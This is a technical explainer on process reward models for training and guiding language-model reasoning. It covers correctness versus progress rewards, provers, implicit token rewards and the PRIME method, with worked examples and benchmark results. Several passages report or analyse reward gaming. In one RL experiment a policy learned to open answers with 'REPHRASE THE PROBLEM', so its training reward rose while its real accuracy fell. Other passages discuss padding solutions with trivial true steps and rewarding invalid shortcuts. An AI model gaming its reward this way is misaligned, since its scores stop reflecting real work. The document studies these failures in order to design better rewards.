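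Some PRMs, such as ThinkPRM, now write a critique before giving a score. According to *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026), ThinkPRM needs far fewer step labels than a conventional PRM. However, writing critiques takes extra tokens, and a critique as long as the solution doubles the number generated. *GPRM* writes an analysis that ends in a verdict, and judges each step in light of the steps that follow it. When it guides a search, the model therefore has to finish the solution before *GPRM* can score the next step.

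### Training without step labels

Final answers are much cheaper than step labels, and a PRM can learn from them without sampled continuations. (Methods that derive token rewards from an outcome-trained model are one way to do this.) Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, start from the principle that one wrong step makes a solution wrong. Their PRM gives an error probability $p_t$ to the text up to each step, and training combines these into a single prediction for the solution:

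$$P = \sum_t w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}} .$$

Training then compares $P$ with the outcome, which is 1 for a wrong final answer and 0 for a right one. Steps with a high error probability get more weight in $P$, and a smaller $\alpha$ increases this effect. In the shirt solution that charged tax on the old price, suppose the PRM gives the four lines error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. With $\alpha = 1$, $P$ is 0.61. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it is 0.85, closer to the highest of the four.

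Using only the highest probability follows the principle more literally, but it failed in a preliminary experiment. The PRM could predict the outcome from the complete solution, so it learned to score only the last step and became an ORM. The weighted sum gives every step some influence. The PRM can still learn that the first two lines are sound, because similar lines also appear in solutions with right answers, where training pushes all the error probabilities down.

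Jia and colleagues trained on the Math-Shepherd solutions without the step labels. Their average ProcessBench score was 40.2 with a 7-billion-parameter model and 37.6 with a 3-billion-parameter one. Math-Shepherd's labelling method scored 27.8 and 21.8, and the best alternatives they tested scored 38.1 and 30.9. They used one part of ProcessBench to choose $\alpha$, so their results still relied on some step labels.

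The same larger model scored 56.5 after training on PRM800K, so human labels still give much better results. However, when Jia and colleagues reduced the PRM800K labels to one per solution, the resulting model performed almost as well as a PRM trained on every step label. This suggests that much of the advantage of human labels comes from knowing which right answers rest on bad reasoning, rather than from knowing where each error is.

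*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* also needs no final answers. Its method inserts a plus or minus sign after each step and uses the probability a language model gives each sign. Suppose the probabilities of a plus after the four lines of the same shirt solution are 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4. The probability of a minus after line 3 is then 0.7, so the score for a first error at that line is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.57. The score for no error is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.10.

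The method then scores many solutions together, using the signs on earlier solutions as examples for later ones, and trains a PRM to propose the signs with the highest joint score. This can fail because the proposed signs can be consistent with each other but wrong. Giving every solution the same label sometimes produced a very high score regardless of the real errors, so the researchers had to add a correction.

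On the four parts of ProcessBench, from easiest to hardest, the unsupervised PRM scored 58.3, 52.6, 42.7 and 39.8. The same 14-billion-parameter model scored 49.8, 42.8, 29.4 and 26.6 when it judged each solution separately, using the sign probabilities. Zheng and colleagues got a stronger baseline from this model by prompting it to write critiques and taking a majority vote of eight. That averaged 52.2, compared with about 48 for the PRM. The PRM takes much less compute to run because it doesn't write anything. Training it took 5.5 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for a PRM trained on the human labels.

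When choosing among eight solutions, the unsupervised PRM averaged 60.1% and its supervised counterpart 60.0%. Eight other PRMs scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, so this test again barely separates good labels from bad ones.

### Long solutions and corrected mistakes

All of these methods need solutions divided into steps, usually at blank lines. Zheng and colleagues found that some solutions had a break after every fragment while others ran several arguments together, so they had a language model redo the breaks. Luo and colleagues instead cut solutions by length into about 16 pieces and still trained a useful PRM. They suggested that steps need not be meaningful units. That may not hold for long reasoning, because one sixteenth of a 30,000-token solution is almost 1,900 tokens, long enough for a single score to cover both a mistake and its correction.

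Corrected mistakes are a problem even when the steps are short. Suppose the wrong remainder in A2 is followed by "Check: 4 × 506 = 2024, so the remainder is 2", and the solution goes on to the right answer. An annotator following the PRM800K rules stops at A2 and never labels the correction. If a PRM gives A2 a score near zero, multiplying the step scores gives the whole solution a score near zero too. The weakest-link method has a similar problem because it treats a solution as wrong from its first error onward, although Jia and colleagues say the method can be adapted to reasoning with backtracking. Sampled continuations work better here because the success rate falls at the mistake and rises again at the correction.

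*ExComm* (2026) extends the ProcessBench prompt to also ask the judge whether later steps recovered from the first error. The developer still has to decide how to reward the wrong step and the step that corrects it. Scoring both as correct would ignore the error, while penalizing the error without crediting the correction would give the policy little reason to check its work.

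## Should a step be rewarded for being correct or for making progress?

Most human labels score a step by whether it is correct. Scores from sampled continuations estimate how likely a right answer is after the step. A score can also measure how much the step changed that likelihood, which is the step's progress, or its advantage under the policy that generated the continuations.

These measures give different results even on an easy problem. In the table below, a model makes the tax mistake while solving the shirt problem, then corrects it. The chances of success are invented.

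| Step | Correct | Chance of success after it | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| (prompt only) | – | 0.75 | – |
| 1. We need the price after the discount and the tax | 1 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 2. The discount is 5, so the reduced price is 15 | 1 | 0.90 | +0.15 |
| 3. The tax is 10% of 20, which is 2 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| 4. But the tax applies to the reduced price, so it is 1.50 | 1 | 0.95 | +0.85 |
| 5. The total is 16.50 | 1 | 1.00 | +0.05 |

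Line 1 only restates the question. It gets full marks for correctness and 0.75 for the chance of success, but zero for progress, because the chance was already 0.75 before the model wrote anything. Line 4, which rescues the solution, gets the same mark for correctness and by far the highest score for progress.

Rewarding progress also handles corrected mistakes sensibly. Lines 3 and 4 together earn −0.80 + 0.85 = +0.05, the same as getting the tax right the first time, so the model gains nothing by making a mistake in order to fix it.

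### Why the chance of success can mislead

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that the chance of success after a step depends on both how good the step is and how good everything before it was. Their example is a beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only the best few. In the example, the search has two partial solutions, samples three next steps from each, and keeps two of the six results.

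| Starting position | Chance before | Chance after each step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.60 | 0.70, 0.55, 0.50 | +0.10, −0.05, −0.10 |
| Weak | 0.30 | 0.50, 0.35, 0.25 | +0.20, +0.05, −0.05 |

A search that ranks results by their chance of success keeps those at 0.70 and 0.55. The step that led to 0.55 slightly lowered the chance of success, but it ranks above a step that raised it by 0.20 because it started from a better position.

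Keeping the harmful step is defensible, since its 0.55 chance of success is still higher than the helpful step's 0.50. The argument against it is about exploration. Both surviving results now share the same beginning, and if that beginning has a hidden flaw, the search has no alternative. Setlur and colleagues therefore rank steps by the chance of success plus a multiple of the progress. With a multiple of 0.5, the harmful step scores 0.55 + 0.5 × (−0.05) = 0.525 and the helpful one scores 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.60, so the search keeps a result from each starting position.

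The damage was greater in reinforcement learning. Setlur and colleagues took a PRM that predicted the original policy's chance of success and added its scores to the outcome reward. The training reward kept rising while accuracy on test problems quickly fell. When they used a strong second model's chance of success instead, the policy learned to open its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A strong model can still solve the problem after a restatement, so the restatement scores well. One such answer gave the number of ways to choose a committee of 4 from 25 people as 104,005 instead of 12,650.

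This bonus affects training because each update uses only a sample of the possible next steps, so a restatement with a positive score becomes more likely whenever it is sampled. The bonus would have no effect if each update averaged over all possible next steps, because at any given point the chance of success and the progress differ by the same amount for every step.

Summing the chances over a whole solution creates another problem, which remains even with exact values and unlimited data. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia et al.) proves this with a task of two choices. The first choice, left or right, earns nothing. The second earns 1 or 0 after going left, and 2/3 or 1/2 after going right. The best route is to go left and then pick the option that earns 1.

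Now suppose the step scores come from a policy that goes left and always makes the worse second choice. Its expected reward is 0 after going left and 1/2 after going right. The table shows the total score for the better ending on each side.

| Route | True reward | Sum of expected rewards | Sum of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then the better choice | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Right, then the better choice | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

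A learner that maximises the sum of expected rewards goes right and loses a third of the available reward. The sums of progress match the true rewards exactly, and this is no coincidence. Write $A^\mu$ for progress measured under a policy $\mu$, $J(\pi)$ for the expected true reward of the policy $\pi$, and $J_{A^\mu}(\pi)$ for its expected total progress. Jia and colleagues show that

$$J_{A^\mu}(\pi) = J(\pi) - J(\mu).$$

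For written solutions, this is the same cancellation as in potential-based shaping. The last term does not depend on $\pi$, so the policy that makes the most total progress also has the highest true reward, however bad $\mu$ is. But the scorer must be accurate. In the paper's bound, the possible loss from scorer errors grows in proportion to the number of steps, and also with a coverage measure that can be very large for text.

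### Whose progress?

The theorem allows any policy to be used to measure progress, but the obvious choice, the policy being trained, adds nothing on average to what the outcome reward already provides.

To see why, start with the objective that Setlur and colleagues maximise:

$$J(\pi) + \alpha \sum_{h} \mathbb{E}_{s_h \sim \pi'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a_h \sim \pi}\big[A^{\mu}(s_h, a_h)\big].$$

The first term is the outcome reward. The second adds up the progress of each step $a_h$, with a weight $\alpha$, over partial solutions $s_h$ written by the previous version of the policy, $\pi'$. In the policy gradient, each step then receives the credit

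$$Q^{\pi}(s_h, a_h) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s_h, a_h),$$

where $Q^\pi$ is the policy's own chance of success after the step.

If $\mu$ is the policy itself, both terms carry the same information. $Q^\pi$ is the policy's own progress plus its chance of success before the step. That earlier chance acts as a baseline and doesn't affect the average update, which leaves $1 + \alpha$ times the policy's own progress. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a step worth +0.20 counts as +0.30 and a step worth −0.05 counts as −0.075. The average update is 1.5 times as large and points in the same direction, so raising the learning rate would have the same effect.

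This result is about averages, so an accurate estimate of the policy's own progress can still remove noise, as a good value function does. VinePPO, a method from the same year, estimates the policy's own advantages from fresh continuations. Setlur and colleagues classify it as this special case and expect smaller gains from it. But their theory assumes exact values, so it has no estimation noise for such a method to remove.

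Measuring progress under a different policy, called the prover, gives new information. A very strong prover is useless because it succeeds from almost anywhere, even after a wrong step, so steps barely change its chances. A very weak one is useless too, because it fails from almost anywhere. A prover of intermediate strength can be built by letting the original policy make $K$ independent attempts and keeping the best. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and a checker always recognises a right answer, this best-of-$K$ prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. For example, if the policy succeeds 10% of the time after a bad step and 30% after a good one, a best-of-4 prover succeeds about 34% and 76% of the time, which widens the gap between the two steps from 20 to about 42 percentage points.

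| Prover | After the bad step | After the good step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Best of 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Best of 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

A prover must also broadly agree with the policy about which steps help. A solver that only uses geometry might make great progress from a diagram that an algebra-minded policy cannot use. Setlur and colleagues prove that, for a small update of a certain kind, the improvement in the policy is at least proportional to

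$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\operatorname{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\mu}(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\mu}(s,a)\,A^{\pi}(s,a)\big]\Big].$$

The variance is large when the prover's progress differs a lot between the policy's possible next steps. The product is negative when the prover and the policy benefit from opposite steps. Neither term includes the prover's overall success rate, so a weak model can help train a stronger one.

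In a toy task that illustrates this, the policy writes ten tokens and earns a reward only if they contain a hidden sequence. With a suitable prover, the policy reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 1,000 updates, while training with the outcome reward alone took more than 10,000. Provers that were too weak or too strong gave no benefit.

If total progress under any prover equals the true reward minus a constant, as in the theorem of Jia and colleagues, then training on the total would push the model in the same average direction with every prover. The choice of prover matters only because Setlur and colleagues credit a step with its own progress and leave out the progress of later steps. They argue that their progress term is a form of potential-based shaping, so it leaves the best policy unchanged, but that guarantee applies when a step's credit also includes the later rewards.

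In the two-choice task, rewarding progress can favour the worse route. If the policy already makes the better second choice on both sides, the prover is the same bad one, and $\alpha = 1$, going left gets a credit of 1 + 0 = 1 and going right gets 2/3 + 1/2 = 7/6. The update therefore favours going right, although going left is better. It favours going left only if $\alpha$ is below 2/3. Progress under a prover is thus a hint about where to explore, and it can be wrong. Experiments are needed to find out whether it helps on real problems.

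### The Gemma experiments

Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned Google's open Gemma 2 models, in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on MATH. They then trained PRMs to predict progress under various provers. They call such a PRM a process advantage verifier (PAV).

They first used PAVs for search with all three model sizes. Beam search with a PAV was 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate than sampling complete solutions and choosing one with an ORM. For the 2B policy, a best-of-4 prover did better than best-of-2 or best-of-32. For the 27B policy, the 9B model was a better prover than the 27B model itself.

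The reinforcement learning experiments used only the two smaller models. Each started from a version that had also been fine-tuned on its own correct solutions, and the main baseline was the same training with only the outcome reward. Accuracy was measured on 500 MATH test problems.

| | 2B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of updates | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Weight on progress ($\alpha$) | 5 | 3 |
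| Accuracy with a PAV, average of three runs | 25.8% | 55.7% |
| Gain over the outcome reward alone | 7 points | 6 points |
| Reduction in updates for equal accuracy | 6-fold | 5-fold |

The three runs at each size differed by less than 0.3 points, so the gains are unlikely to come from a lucky random seed. The fine-tuned 2B model was the best prover for both policies. The policy being trained soon became stronger than this prover, but a PAV based on it continued to help. Setlur and colleagues also tried to make the stronger 9B prover more useful by giving it less credit when it needed more steps to finish. It still trained the 2B policy less well than the plain 2B prover did, apparently because the 9B model tended to discard the partial solution and start over.

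They attribute the gains to better exploration. Unlike an outcome reward, a PAV can reward a promising step even if the solution later goes wrong. The results for repeated attempts fit this explanation. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the 2B model trained on outcomes alone solved fewer problems than it had before reinforcement learning, perhaps because its answers had become too similar. The PAV-trained model stayed more than 7 points ahead of the outcome-trained one at every number of attempts up to 128.

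Using a PAV reduced the number of updates six-fold, but it reduced computation only about 2.4-fold because the PAV scored each of about ten steps separately. In the 2025 version of the paper, Setlur and colleagues estimate that the 2B model needed about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations of reinforcement learning with a PAV, and 5.9 × 10¹⁸ to reach the same accuracy without one.

Labeling the PAV's training data takes additional compute. The dataset for each policy contained more than 300,000 partial solutions with estimated success rates, and each estimate used 20 continuations, for a total of at least 6 million. If these averaged 100 tokens, a 2B prover would need roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations to generate them, or about 70% of what the PAV saved. Training the PAV, a 9B model, adds to that. The method therefore makes most sense when a developer can reuse the PAV, for instance to guide search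 after training.

These are 2024 results on small models whose solutions had at most 512 tokens, far shorter than the reasoning of current models. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) has since tested part of the work independently. It used Qwen models to label 80,000 solutions with the method of Setlur and colleagues, and compared these progress labels with ordinary success rates. A PRM trained on the progress labels chose correct answers to 47.2% of MATH test problems, compared with 45.4% for a PRM trained on success rates. On PRMBench, which tests the judgement of individual steps, they scored 49.6 and 38.8. The progress labels required 2.4 times as many generated tokens as the success rates. These results support using progress labels to train PRMs that choose solutions, but they do not test the gain in reinforcement learning.

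Lee and colleagues also propose a measure of progress that needs no continuations and takes much less compute. It is the rise in the log-probability that a language model gives to the right answer after a step, minus the average rise for several plausible wrong answers. If a step doubles the probability of the right answer and halves that of each wrong one, it scores ln 2 + ln 2 = 1.39. A restatement that changes none of these probabilities scores 0. Labelling this way took 84% less time than sampling continuations, and the resulting PRM scored 58.8 on PRMBench. The measure was noisy for the first steps of a solution, where the model is still far from an answer.

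*Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) extends the idea to long reasoning, in which a model may make several attempts before it answers. The method measures progress once per attempt instead of once per line. The prover, which can be the same model with its thinking cut short, reads the attempts so far and guesses the answer. An attempt earns a bonus if it makes that guess more likely to be right.

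### The case for correctness

Setlur and colleagues reject correctness as the target because a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps on the way to an answer. That is a good reason if only the final answer matters, but rewarding progress can mean rewarding wrong steps, which is a serious problem if the reasoning matters too.

Suppose a model has to simplify 16/64 and writes "cancel the 6s, which leaves 1/4". The answer is right, but the method is invalid. Any prover that can copy out the answer will succeed after this line, so the step earns at least as much credit for progress as a proper simplification. An annotator who checks correctness would reject it. Training on many fractions would eventually discourage the trick, because it nearly always fails (on 15/54 it also gives 1/4, when the answer is 5/18). But some errors rarely change the answer, such as an unproved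 claim that happens to be true, and rewarding progress does little to discourage them. Jia and colleagues cite catching mistakes in solutions with right answers as an advantage of step-level feedback. The ProcessBench annotators found many such mistakes on hard problems.

Correctness is also much easier for a person to check. A reader can verify that 10% of 15 is 1.50, but can't tell from a line alone whether it raised a particular 2B model's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.5. A correctness label stays valid when the policy changes or the developer switches to another model. It can also cover proofs and open-ended arguments, which sampled continuations cannot.

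If each correct line earns a point, a model can raise its score by padding a solution with true statements that are easy to produce. The restatement in the shirt solution earns as much as the correction that saved it. Scoring a solution by its worst step removes the incentive to pad, but still gives no credit for finding the key idea.

A developer can combine the two criteria and reward a step only if it is both correct and useful. The positive and neutral labels in PRM800K roughly distinguish steps that are both from steps that are only correct. Giving neutral steps a reward of zero would mean the restatement earns nothing, and the cancelled 6s would still be rejected. However, a step's usefulness would then be a person's opinion rather than a measured change in the chance of success.

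## How can every token get its own reward?

Estimating progress from sampled continuations is impractical for individual tokens. With 8 continuations after each token, a 10,000-token solution would need 80,000 continuations. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows how to score every token using only final answers. The method compares the probabilities that two language models give to the same text.

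### A reward from two probabilities

The reference model stays fixed. The reward model starts as a copy of it and changes during training. The reward for a solution $y$ is

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where $\pi_\phi(y)$ is the reward model's probability for the solution, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the reference model's, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets the scale. The reward is positive if the reward model finds the solution more likely than the reference model does.

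A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, each given the text before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

$$r(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}.$$

Each term is the reward for one token. Yuan and colleagues call the result an implicit PRM because it produces process rewards without training on scores for steps or tokens.

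This example treats the words "10% of 20" from the mistaken tax calculation as a complete solution of three tokens. The table uses invented probabilities and $\beta = 1$.

| Token | Reference model | Reward model | Token reward | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| of | 0.90 | 0.99 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −1.39 | −1.29 |

The reference model gives the whole text a probability of 0.288, and the reward model gives it 0.079. The log of 0.079/0.288 is −1.29, which equals the sum of the token rewards. Nearly all of the penalty comes from the wrong token. If the reference model gives the right token, "15", a probability of 0.60 and the reward model gives it 0.90, the reward for writing "15" would have been +0.41.

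Training needs only outcome labels. It uses the cross-entropy loss of an outcome reward model, but with a single prediction for the whole solution, $\sigma(r(y))$, where $\sigma(r) = 1/(1+e^{-r})$ turns the reward into a number between 0 and 1. The three-token solution has a reward of $-1.29$, so the prediction is $\sigma(-1.29) \approx 0.22$, and the loss is small if the answer is wrong.

An update raises the log-probability of every token in a correct solution and lowers it for every token in a wrong one, weighting all tokens within a solution equally. As with GRPO, only comparing many solutions can show that the mistake was "20" and not "10% of". A reward model has the advantage that it can apply what it has learned from thousands of other problems to a new solution, if that learning generalises.

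### What a token's score means

The running sum is the implicit PRM's estimate of how good the solution is so far. Write $q_t$ for the sum after token $t$. Yuan and colleagues prove that

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\,r(y)/\beta} \,\big|\, y_{\le t}\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over all the ways the reference model might finish the solution, weighted toward high rewards. In the example, the reference model follows "10% of" with "20" 40% of the time, for a final reward of −1.29, and with "15" 60% of the time, for a final reward of +0.50. The ordinary average of these rewards is −0.22, but the running sum at that point is +0.10 because the higher reward gets extra weight.

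$\beta$ controls how optimistic the running sum is. The sum approaches the average final reward when $\beta$ is very large and the reward of the best continuation when $\beta$ is very small. Yuan and colleagues compare these limits to the soft and hard labels from sampled continuations, and suggest that a value in between could avoid the errors of both. They used $\beta = 0.05$, so if half the continuations had a reward of +1 and half had −1, the running sum would be 0.97, almost as high as the best outcome.

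They also describe the running sum as an exact expectation of the outcome reward, which is true only of the reward that the model has learned. The identity holds for any two language models, even if one is a reward model trained on random labels, because each model's probabilities add up to one. It guarantees that the token scores are consistent with the score for the whole solution, but not that either is accurate.

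For the same reason, the scores are not probabilities of success. The running sum starts at zero for every problem, easy or hard. If the reference model solves a problem 75% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.05, the average reward of its right solutions cannot exceed $0.05 \times \ln(1/0.75) = 0.014$, and $\sigma(0.014)$ is only 0.504. The reward model can still separate right solutions from wrong ones by giving the wrong ones very negative rewards, so its scores are useful for comparing solutions to the same problem.

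In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise the more serious objection that outcome labels barely constrain how the reward is divided among the tokens. Giving each of the three tokens a reward of −0.43 would produce the same total, and the same loss, as putting the whole penalty on "20". Comparisons between solutions narrow the possibilities, but the model may still learn to reward formatting or other features that merely correlate with right answers.

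Gao and colleagues tested this on ProcessBench. An implicit PRM based on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had an average $F_1$ of 25.4 for locating errors, compared with 39.1 for their own method, which also used only outcome labels. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the scores were 42.2 and 45.6. The solutions in ProcessBench are formatted differently from those the reward models trained on, which may explain part of the weakness.

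Yuan and colleagues evaluated their PRMs by selection, which is a less demanding test. They trained on eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems, then had the PRM choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions to MATH problems. The PRM trained with cross-entropy loss chose correctly 48.4% of the time on average, and a version trained on pairs of right and wrong solutions reached 50.4%. Their reimplementation of Math-Shepherd reached 47.8% and took 38.8 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version. However, ranking solutions by the untrained reference model's probabilities scored 45.8%, so the reward training added only a few points.

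Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no improvement. Yuan and colleagues warn against concluding that step labels are useless, because these labels were noisy and there may be better ways to train on them.

### PRIME, step by step

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, used these token rewards to train a policy. Their method, PRIME, starts the policy, the reward model and the reference model as copies of one model, so every token reward is zero at first. Each training step then goes as follows:

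1. Take 256 problems and sample 4 solutions to each from the policy.
2. Check the answers. A mathematics solution earns 1 or 0, and a program earns the fraction of tests it passes.
3. Drop the problems that the policy solves too often or too rarely.
4. Compute the token rewards from the reward model and the reference model.
5. Update the reward model on the same solutions, using the outcomes as labels.
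6. For each token, compute one return from the token rewards and another from the outcome, and add them.
7. Update the policy with PPO's clipped loss, which limits how far a single update can move it.

The token rewards come from the reward model before its update in step 5. Cui and colleagues also tried rescoring the solutions after the update. The reward model's scores became more accurate, but the policy's training rewards were about the same.

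Step 6 uses RLOO's comparison with the other solutions for both returns. Write $r_s$ for the reward of token $s$, $b$ for the average token reward in the other solutions to the problem, $R$ for the outcome and $\bar R$ for the average outcome of the other solutions. The credit for token $t$ is

$$A_t = \sum_{s=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,s-t}\,(r_s - b) \;+\; R - \bar R .$$

Suppose the three-token solution failed, the other three solutions succeeded, $b$ is 0.10 and $\gamma$ is 1. The outcome part is −1 for every token. The token parts are −1.59, −1.49 and −1.49, so the totals are −2.59, −2.49 and −2.49. The correct "10%" gets a slightly lower total than the mistaken "20" because the sum for each token includes the rewards of all later ones. Only tokens after the mistake would have sums without its penalty of −1.39.

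Including later rewards is legitimate, since an early token can cause a later mistake. But it means that the division into tokens does less than one might expect. With $\gamma = 1$, the token rewards from $t$ to the end add up to

$$r(y) - q_{t-1},$$

the reward model's score for the finished solution minus the running sum before the token. The running sum depends only on earlier text, so it acts as a baseline and leaves the average update unchanged. On average, the token rewards therefore push the policy in the same direction as a single score from the reward model at the end of the solution would. (Subtracting $b$ once per token adds a preference for shorter or longer solutions, depending on its sign.) The final score also stays in the sum instead of going to zero, so PRIME lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping, and errors in the reward model can change which policy is best.

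One of PRIME's experiments fits this analysis. Cui and colleagues compared two ways of adding an implicit PRM to the basic policy gradient with $\gamma = 1$. Using the running sum only as a baseline gave each token a credit of $R - q_{t-1}$, and the policy averaged 36.6% on seven benchmarks. Using the token rewards as rewards gave each token a credit of $R + r(y) - q_{t-1}$, and the policy averaged 37.8%. Without an implicit PRM, it averaged 36.0%. The two formulas differ only by $r(y)$, the score for the whole solution, so the additional 1.2 points cannot come from token-level detail. Cui and colleagues conclude that PRMs work better as reward models than as value models, but the running sum may also be a poor baseline for $R$ because it isn't on the same scale.

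### What PRIME achieved

In the main experiment, Cui and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 230,000 solutions written by a larger Llama model, then compared PRIME with RLOO using outcome rewards alone. PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% of the steps, and its final training reward was 6.9% higher. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the average covers five mathematics and two programming benchmarks.

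| Training | Step | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 3.3 | 66.2 | 28.8 |
| Outcome only | 240 | 20.0 | 73.2 | 36.9 |
| PRIME | 80 | 20.0 | 68.2 | 36.8 |
| PRIME | 160 | 13.3 | 72.0 | 36.5 |
| PRIME | 240 | 20.0 | 78.2 | 41.0 |
| PRIME | 320 | 16.7 | 77.8 | 41.7 |
| PRIME | 592 | 26.7 | 79.2 | 43.9 |

PRIME leads by 4.1 points at step 240, but a single checkpoint is not a reliable measure of the size of the lead. PRIME's average did not improve between steps 80 and 160, then rose by 4.5 points over the next 80. AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, has only 30 problems a year, so one problem changes a year's score by 3.3 points. The improvement persisted at steps 320 and 592, and PRIME also helped other algorithms at step 240. It raised the average by 1.7 points with GRPO, 1.8 with the basic policy gradient and 3.6 with PPO.

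Cui and colleagues also skipped the fine-tuning and applied PRIME directly to base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Both improved much faster at first, and the larger one gained more. But progress stalled after about 50 steps, possibly because the solutions had become less varied.

Comparing by training steps makes PRIME look more efficient than it is, because each of its steps takes more computation. PRIME generates no extra text, but it runs two additional models over every solution and trains one of them. By a common rule of thumb, running a model takes about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and a training update takes about 6. An outcome-only step therefore takes about 10 operations per parameter for each token: 2 to generate the token, 2 to recompute its probability and 6 to update the policy. PRIME adds 2 for the reference model, 2 for the reward model's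 scores and 6 for the reward model's update, which doubles the total.

On this estimate, PRIME uses a fifth less arithmetic because it needs only 40% of the steps. Its benchmark lead disappears at equal arithmetic, since 120 PRIME steps use as much arithmetic as 240 outcome-only steps, and PRIME scored slightly below the outcome-only result of 36.9% at both step 80 and step 160. PRIME should compare better on elapsed time, because generation is slow for its amount of arithmetic and both methods generate the same number of solutions per step. PRIME can also use the policy's own recorded probabilities instead of the reference model's, which saves one pass and gave similar training rewards.

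### A reward model that keeps up with the policy

A policy trained against a fixed reward model eventually produces solutions that the model misjudges. Updating a conventional PRM requires new step labels for the policy's latest solutions, but PRIME can update its PRM using the outcomes it has already checked.

To test how much the updates matter, Cui and colleagues trained a separate implicit PRM on 500,000 additional solutions from Llama and Qwen models. They used it in two training runs, keeping it fixed in one and updating it in the other. They measured its accuracy by pairing right and wrong solutions from the policy and checking whether the right one had the higher reward. The fixed model's accuracy started high but gradually fell. The updated model's accuracy rose, and the policy trained with it reached higher training rewards and did better on the benchmarks.

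A reward model that started as a copy of the policy did better still, although it had no prior reward training. Cui and colleagues suggest this was because it learned only from the policy's own solutions, while the 500,000 other solutions came from different models. Starting from a copy also makes PRIME simpler to use because it removes a stage of training.

The experiment is good evidence for updating the reward model, but it measures accuracy only on whole solutions, which the answer checker could already grade. It doesn't show whether the token rewards also became more accurate. A fall in the fixed model's accuracy doesn't prove that the policy was exploiting it, since unfamiliar solutions could also lower accuracy.

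### Reruns and rival methods

Gao and colleagues reran PRIME on four small models, using training data released by the PRIME team, and found much smaller gains than in the original experiment. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five mathematics benchmarks, with eight attempts per problem.

| Starting model | GRPO, outcome only | PRIME | GRPO with prefix values | The same, plus unwritten tokens |
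|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 14.5 | 15.2 | 16.3 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.5 | 34.4 | 36.3 | 37.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.8 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10.3 |

PRIME was less than a point ahead of outcome-only training on the Qwen models and slightly behind on the Llama models. Gao and colleagues were promoting a rival method and had less reason to find the best settings for PRIME. Even so, a lead of about four points does not seem reliable on other models.

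Gao and colleagues keep the log ratios but train them differently. PRIME's loss applies only to the total reward of a finished solution. Their method trains the average token reward up to each point to predict the final outcome from there, so every partial solution has its own target. This is close to how a standard outcome reward model trains, and it addresses their objection about dividing the reward. Giving later points more weight made the model better at selecting among finished solutions, while giving earlier points more weight made it better at locating errors.

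The last column of the table adds feedback on tokens that the policy did not write. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so log ratios can roughly substitute for the values of alternative actions that the poker method AIVAT requires. When the policy writes "10% of 20", the reward model also scores "15", so the update can make "15" more likely without sampling it. Gao and colleagues do this for every token to which the policy gives at least a minimum probability. With the same reward model, this feedback added between 0.1 and 1.4 points. They caution that the score for such a token is neither a change in the probability of success nor an unbiased estimate of the eventual return.

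For agents that act in several turns, a token may be too small a unit. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) gives one log-ratio reward to each action, such as a command or a message. Its reward model learns from pairs of attempts at the same task, so it only needs to know which attempt went better. The paper presents this as an advantage over PRIME, which it describes as limited to outcomes that are simply right or wrong. (PRIME did use fractional outcomes for programs.)

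*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, discusses a general objection that the designers of the PURE method raised to summing process rewards. PRM scores are imperfect, so adding many of them accumulates their errors. Log-ratio rewards are partly protected against this. With $\gamma = 1$, blaming the wrong token doesn't affect the total, and only errors in the score for the whole solution and in the running sum remain. A discount weakens this protection because the terms no longer cancel exactly.

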